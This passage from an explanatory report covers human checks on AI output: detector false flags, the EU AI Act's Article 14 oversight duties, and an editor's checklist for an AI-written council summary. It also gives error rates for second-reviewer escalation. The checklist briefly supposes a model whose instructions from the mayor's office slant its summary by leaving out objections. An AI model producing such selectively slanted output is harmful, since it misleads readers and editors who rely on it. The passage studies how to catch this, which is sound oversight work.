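Recent human writing is harder to use as a test, because nobody knows which authors had help from AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of texts from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, with much higher rates outside science and technology. Some of those flags may be correct. Accused authors face the same uncertainty, since drafts and notes can support a denial but seldom prove it. In Johnston (2026), *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, writers who say editors falsely accused them wonder what triggered the result.

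### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include marking exams and screening job applicants. A chatbot that drafts news stories is usually not high-risk, so the article covers only some of the people whose job is to check AI output.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The article specifically says they should be able to remain aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article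 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act does not prescribe a checklist or set a minimum hit rate, so an overseer with the power to reverse decisions might still miss most of those that need reversing.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. When an organisation must comply therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal and the kind of system it uses.

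### Checklists for source checks and escalation

A checklist may be more useful to professionals as a way to make sure everyone does the same checks and knows what to do when one fails. An organisation can give its staff the original documents, time to read them and a colleague to consult, which an ordinary reader often lacks, so the list doesn't have to make anyone better at judging style.

For example, an editor might use this list for an AI-written summary of the council meeting that cut the library's hours.

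| Check | When it fails | What the editor does |
|---|---|---|
| Open every reference | A reference doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | Removes the claim and checks the whole summary |
| Compare names, dates and figures with the minutes | Any of them differs | Corrects it and records the error |
| Compare the objections in the minutes with those in the summary | The summary leaves out a main objection | Sends both to a second editor |
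| Find out who instructed the model and how | The mayor's office wrote the instructions | Has someone write a new summary from the minutes |

Each check has a clear condition for failure, unlike the entries on the LeSiE list. The third check can reveal a slanted selection that the editor would miss by only confirming each sentence of the summary. The fourth covers something that no one could settle by inspecting the text.

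Escalating to a second person helps most when the first check is already good. If an output counts as suspect only when two people flag it separately, and their errors are independent, two of the strong checkers described earlier would find 16 of the 20 manipulated outputs and raise two or three false alarms, while two of the weak ones would find seven and raise 157. In practice a second check helps less than this because people share the same mistaken ideas, as Jakesch and colleagues found with online profiles. A second editor who rereads the same text for tone may repeat the first one's mistake, but opening the minutes would give them new evidence.

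The evidence that checklists help people whose job is to check AI output is mostly indirect. Professional fact-checkers and Moore and Hancock's older adults did well by leaving the page. A definite cut-off helped in Verschuere and colleagues' experiments on lying, although the replication found much weaker support. But Heuer and Glassman's participants made little use of the fact-checking step on their list, so an organisation would need to confirm that staff open the references. None of these studies tested a checking procedure in a professional team and counted the errors it missed.
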